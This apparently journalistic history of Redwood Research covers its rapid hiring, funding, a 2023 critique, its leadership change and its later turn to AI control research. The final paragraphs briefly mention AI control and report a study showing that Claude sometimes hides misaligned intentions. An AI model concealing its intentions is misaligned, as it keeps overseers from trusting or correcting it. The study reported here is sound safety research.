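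According to *Astra Fellowship Apply by May 3rd*, a recruiting post for the 2026 round, 80% of the first Astra fellows went on to full-time jobs in AI safety. That would be about 16 people, though as with MLAB, some would surely have found such jobs anyway. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, told Constellation that they first worked with their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra. Alex Mallen, a former visiting fellow, thinks he probably would not have got a job at Redwood without the visit, at least not within a year. Constellation chose which statements to publish, so they show that the office could make a difference but not how often it did.

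## Why did Redwood grow and shrink, and how did Buck Shlegeris come to lead it?

Redwood grew quickly because its leaders thought alignment research needed more employers, and they had the money to become a big one. It shrank largely because they had hired people before working out what kind of research to do. Shlegeris became chief executive in 2023, probably around the end of August, when Thomas moved to Constellation's payroll.

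### Doubling every six months

On Redwood Research's podcast, Shlegeris recalls that in 2021 Redwood planned to double its technical staff every six months, a strategy he now calls "ambitious and foolish". Growing from six people at that rate would have given Redwood almost 100 by mid-2023, about as many as Thomas thought worked in the whole field in 2021. Redwood roughly kept to that rate for a year.

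| When | People | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 6 or 7 | All staff |
| October 2021 | 10 | All staff |
| Mid-2022 | about 20 | Staff and interns, some part-time |
| March 2023 | 10 | Researchers, including those on trial |
| Late 2023 | 4 | Full-time staff |
| After July 2024 | 2 | Shlegeris and Greenblatt |
| 2025 | 12 | Full-time employees |

Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, which draws on tax filings, gives a much higher figure of 38 employees in 2022. But that includes the people who ran Constellation, and probably everyone who was on the payroll at any point in the year.

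Shlegeris says that having a lot of people research AI safety seemed good at the time. Funding was plentiful, talented newcomers were arriving, and effective altruism was becoming better known. He and his colleagues also expected to quickly become better than others at managing large amounts of safety research. He still thinks the idea wasn't totally crazy.

### The money

The anonymous critics who wrote about Redwood in March 2023 knew of just over $21 million in funding. About $20 million came from Open Philanthropy and $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk. They estimated that a third of the total was for Constellation. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had promised a further $6.6 million, but Redwood never received it.

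Open Philanthropy's own figures match the critics'. It recommended four grants to Redwood in 2021, totalling $9.42 million. In August 2022 it recommended another $10.7 million to last 18 months, bringing the total to $20.12 million.

Open Philanthropy later gave Redwood another $5.3 million for general support, probably in 2023. According to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation*, it also gave $3 million in June 2023 for the office, which was still a Redwood project at the time.

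The table shows Redwood's finances from its tax filings, as reproduced in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. The figures include Constellation until the two organisations separated in 2023.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Salaries | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million | $0.7 million | $11.6 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $5.1 million | $10.9 million |
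| 2023 | $9.4 million | $12.6 million | $3.3 million | $8.3 million |
| 2024 | about $10,000 | $2.9 million | $0.7 million | $6.5 million |

Redwood's 2022 contributions almost exactly equal Open Philanthropy's August grant plus the $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its 2021 contributions exceeded Open Philanthropy's grants for that year by about $4.5 million, so Redwood probably had another large donor that the critics did not know about. The public versions of the filings leave out donors' names.

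In 2021 Redwood raised almost six times as much as it spent, so a lack of money did not limit it at the start. Losing the FTX grant must have hurt, but at the end of 2022 Redwood still had enough money for about ten months at that year's rate of spending. Neither Shlegeris nor Greenblatt mentions money when explaining why people left.

### The March 2023 critique

The critics thought Redwood had produced some useful research, but much less than they would expect given its funding and prominence. They had talked to current and former staff, shown Redwood a draft, and made corrections.

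The critics argued that Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers. The most experienced had spent four years at OpenAI, which they considered comparable to having just finished a doctorate. Shlegeris had been a software engineer for three years and a researcher at MIRI for two, and Thomas's doctorate was in physics. The one employee with a doctorate in machine learning had recently left. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt had much more experience, but only advised part-time. The critics thought more senior staff would have helped Redwood test its plans before hiring for them. They partly blamed this lack for at least two changes of direction that had led to several employees losing their jobs.

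Steinhardt replied that Shlegeris was a stronger researcher than most people with doctorates in machine learning. He thought Shlegeris was weaker than them at experiments but very strong on concepts. Some of the critics then revised their opinion of Shlegeris.

Shlegeris has since come close to agreeing that Redwood needed more experienced people. He says Redwood talked seriously about hiring Ethan Perez, who went to Anthropic instead, and Rohin Shah, who stayed at Google DeepMind. He thinks either of them would have made a larger staff work "wildly better". Greenblatt is less sure, because Perez knew less about running experiments in 2022 than he does now, and would have needed to be very opinionated to change Redwood's course.

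The critics also thought Redwood had published too little. Its website listed six research projects, and conferences had accepted two of its papers. Much of the rest was either unpublished or appeared only on the Alignment Forum, which few machine learning researchers outside AI safety read. The critics understood that Redwood meant much of this work to guide its own strategy, but estimated that writing up a project takes only 10–20% of the time spent on it. Some had seen unpublished work and thought it generally worse than the published work.

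The critics compared Redwood with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which received about $3 million a year. They estimated that Redwood had 3.5 times as much funding and judged that its output was not 3.5 times as good. That ratio is too high, because it includes the money for Constellation. If a third of the 2022 grant went to Constellation, the rest comes to about $4.8 million a year over 18 months, or 1.6 times the Berkeley centre's funding. But Redwood was also spending money it had raised earlier. Two-thirds of what it spent in 2022 would be about $8.5 million, or 2.8 times the centre's funding. The critics acknowledged that Redwood compared better by headcount, since the two organisations had similar numbers of people working on alignment.

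Some of the most serious charges concerned how Redwood treated its staff. The critics had heard of several cases in which Redwood dismissed people, some with little warning, after a personal problem or a conflict at work had temporarily made them less productive. Work trials typically last weeks at similar organisations, but some at Redwood had lasted several months, with the longest the critics knew of lasting four. The critics also reported a high rate of burnout, and knew of at least four people who had left, considered leaving or turned down work because of the culture and the lack of diversity, mainly of gender.

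These accounts came from confidential conversations, so outsiders cannot check them. Shlegeris describes a gentler process on the podcast. He says that when a researcher no longer seemed to fit, he would explain how they could try to make the job work, while admitting that it would probably be difficult and that he was not very optimistic. Greenblatt likened this to a performance improvement plan. The description may be accurate for some departures but not all, and Shlegeris was one of the people responsible. The critics had heard that Redwood's leaders already knew about the problem, were changing who managed the research team, and planned to give people feedback or two months' notice instead of dismissing them abruptly.

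The critics also worried that Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, was too close to Redwood to judge it impartially. Karnofsky sat on Redwood's board while helping to run Open Philanthropy, and many of the foundation's staff worked at Constellation. The critics thought Redwood had less reason to publish when its funder could learn about its work in person. Open Philanthropy named Nick Beckstead, not Karnofsky, as the investigator for the 2021 grants, though this does not show how much Karnofsky's opinion counted.

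Redwood disputed only some of this, mainly the criticisms of its research and its attitude to work culture. Thomas also objected when a commenter used $20 million as the cost of Redwood's research, since about a third of that was for Constellation. In his main reply, he did not discuss the dismissals, the long trials or the ties to Open Philanthropy.

### Thomas's reply

Thomas agreed with more of the critique than he disputed. He said Redwood should not be satisfied with the amount of research it was producing, and he attributed much of the shortfall to the wrong organisational structure and weak management practices.

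He thought Redwood's most important error was trying to grow too quickly. This had strained managers who had little experience and had led to other mistakes, and he felt bad that some employees had an unexpectedly bad time as a result. Redwood had grown without a very clear idea of what kind of research it wanted to produce, or a tested way to do it.

He called this an "unforced error", because Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra had both raised concerns with him several times. He had gone ahead because alignment was a confusing field, and he worried that waiting for an unrealistic degree of clarity would slow Redwood's learning and deny people a chance to contribute. He also seems to have suspected that he tended to worry more about the harm from acting than the harm from holding back. He wrote, "I now think that I was wrong about this."

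Thomas's reasoning was consistent with his view in 2021 that many more people would do alignment research if the right institutions existed. If so, every good applicant Redwood turned away was a loss to the field, provided Redwood had useful work for them to do. Thomas had expected theorists across the field to come up with much of that work, but they did not do so as fast as Redwood hired.

The warnings also complicate the critics' complaint about Open Philanthropy. Two people at the foundation were close enough to Redwood to see its main problem and warn Thomas. Yet the foundation recommended a larger sum in 2022 than in 2021. Thomas did not say when he received the warnings, so they may have come too late to affect that decision.

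He expected a smaller Redwood to manage its researchers better and give them more chances to develop. He was "moderately optimistic" about the organisation and felt much better about it than he had six months earlier. In another comment, he said most of Redwood's expected value came from futures in which it produced more valuable research per dollar than it had so far.

### How Redwood shrank

Redwood had already shrunk by the time the critics wrote. Some of those who left had always been temporary. Others had worked on adversarial training, which was not going very well, or were keen on interpretability and left after Redwood's leaders lost faith in it. Shlegeris says that in these cases people often left partly because they wanted to and partly because he wanted them to.

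Some of the remaining staff joined the project on measurement tampering in 2023. Greenblatt recalls that the project could not make good use of many people, because the main difficulty was working out what to do. The staff and Redwood became less excited about each other. Daniel Ziegler, who had led the injury classifier project, left in June 2023, and at least three other technical staff left between June and November.

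Greenblatt thinks Thomas and Shlegeris made most of the decisions about hiring and expansion until early 2023 or slightly later. He hesitantly calls what happened next a "come-to-Jesus moment", in which he learned more about the situation and both men concluded that Redwood had too many people and was not focused enough. Greenblatt was more opposed to a large staff than Shlegeris was, and says he had some influence. His dates are approximate, but Thomas's reply shows that he had reached this conclusion by the spring of 2023.

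### The change of chief executive

Thomas was still chief executive when the critics published their criticism at the end of March 2023. In its tax filing for 2022, Redwood listed him as chairperson and president and Shlegeris as chief technology officer. In its filing for 2023, it listed Shlegeris as chief executive and Thomas as chair of the board. By May 2024, Redwood's website also listed Shlegeris as chief executive.

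The filings do not give the day, but Redwood paid Thomas $183,333 in 2023, exactly eight months' pay at $275,000 a year, and Constellation paid him for the other four months. He seems to have moved to Constellation's payroll at the end of August, a little over two years after Redwood began its alignment research. That fits Redwood's statement that he was chief executive for two years. He could have handed over the title somewhat earlier or later, since Constellation was part of Redwood until 2023 and he could have started running it while Redwood was still paying him.

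It is unclear who proposed the change. Greenblatt says only that as Redwood scaled down, Thomas "ended up basically doing most of the other stuff", leaving Greenblatt, Shlegeris and their colleague Fabien Roger. He seems to mean work other than research, but it is unclear whether that was Redwood's administration, Constellation or both. By then Redwood's research team was small, and Constellation needed someone to run an office used by people from about 20 organisations. It would have made sense for Shlegeris to lead the research and Thomas to run the institution, though neither has given this as the reason.

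Christiano left the board in June 2023 and Karnofsky in November. Cotra joined in 2023 and left in August 2024. At the end of 2024, the three remaining voting members were Thomas, Shlegeris and Ammon Bartram. Thomas was unpaid and spent about two hours a week on the role, according to the 2024 filing reproduced by Siviq.

Redwood listed Thomas as board chair on its website in September 2025. It is unclear whether he still holds the position in December 2026. His biography there also described him as Constellation's chief executive, a job he has since left, so it may not have been up to date.

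### Redwood under Shlegeris

Redwood had four full-time staff when it wrote its first paper on AI control in late 2023. AI control is research on keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned, and it has been Redwood's main subject ever since. At first, though, Shlegeris and Greenblatt seriously considered publishing the paper and some blog posts, dissolving Redwood and going to work at AI companies, where they thought they could best put the ideas into practice.

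That would have been a more direct way to pursue Redwood's original aim of getting companies to adopt alignment techniques. But the plan made hiring difficult. Greenblatt recalls that when staff asked how secure their jobs were, the answer was "Not at all. Who knows?" He says they eventually decided against the plan because of "a bunch of different factors", but he still considers it reasonable.

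After Roger left for Anthropic in July 2024, only Shlegeris and Greenblatt remained. Redwood paid Aryan Bhatt $105,000 as a contractor that year to manage research, and worked with fellows from MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. Redwood spent about $620,000 on computing and access to AI models from its three main suppliers, compared with $740,000 on salaries. It drew on its savings because it received almost no new donations.

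Being small also had disadvantages. A follow-up to the control paper took 16 or 17 months, about four times as long as the original. For some of that time, Bhatt was the only person working on it full-time. Greenblatt thinks it was also inefficient to have so many people joining and leaving the project, and that a small, focused group should have done the early work. So the slow progress was partly due to how Redwood organised people, as it had been in 2022, even though it now had far fewer.

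Redwood had 12 full-time employees by the time Shlegeris and Greenblatt recorded the podcast in 2025, and many more interns and MATS fellows. It planned to grow somewhat over the following six months but was still unsure how many people it wanted. Shlegeris finds it hard to draw general lessons from this, but his main one is that an organisation should work out what it wants to do and be good at before it hires a lot of people. Thomas had said much the same in 2023.

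Shlegeris also worries that he is now too cautious. He thinks Redwood should perhaps hire people just to write about AI safety, but has been afraid to because the case for it is not obvious. He hesitated to spend $1 million, a substantial fraction of Redwood's money, on a dataset. More recently, Good Ventures listed a $1.1 million grant to Redwood for work with outside researchers.

As of May 2026, Redwood Research described its work as researching AI control, gathering evidence that models can strategically deceive people, and advising on misalignment risks. In a study with Anthropic, its researchers showed that Anthropic's model Claude sometimes hides misaligned intentions. Redwood advises Anthropic and Google DeepMind and works with governments. Researchers at AI companies have also built on its control research, the kind of influence Thomas and his co-founders wanted in 2021.
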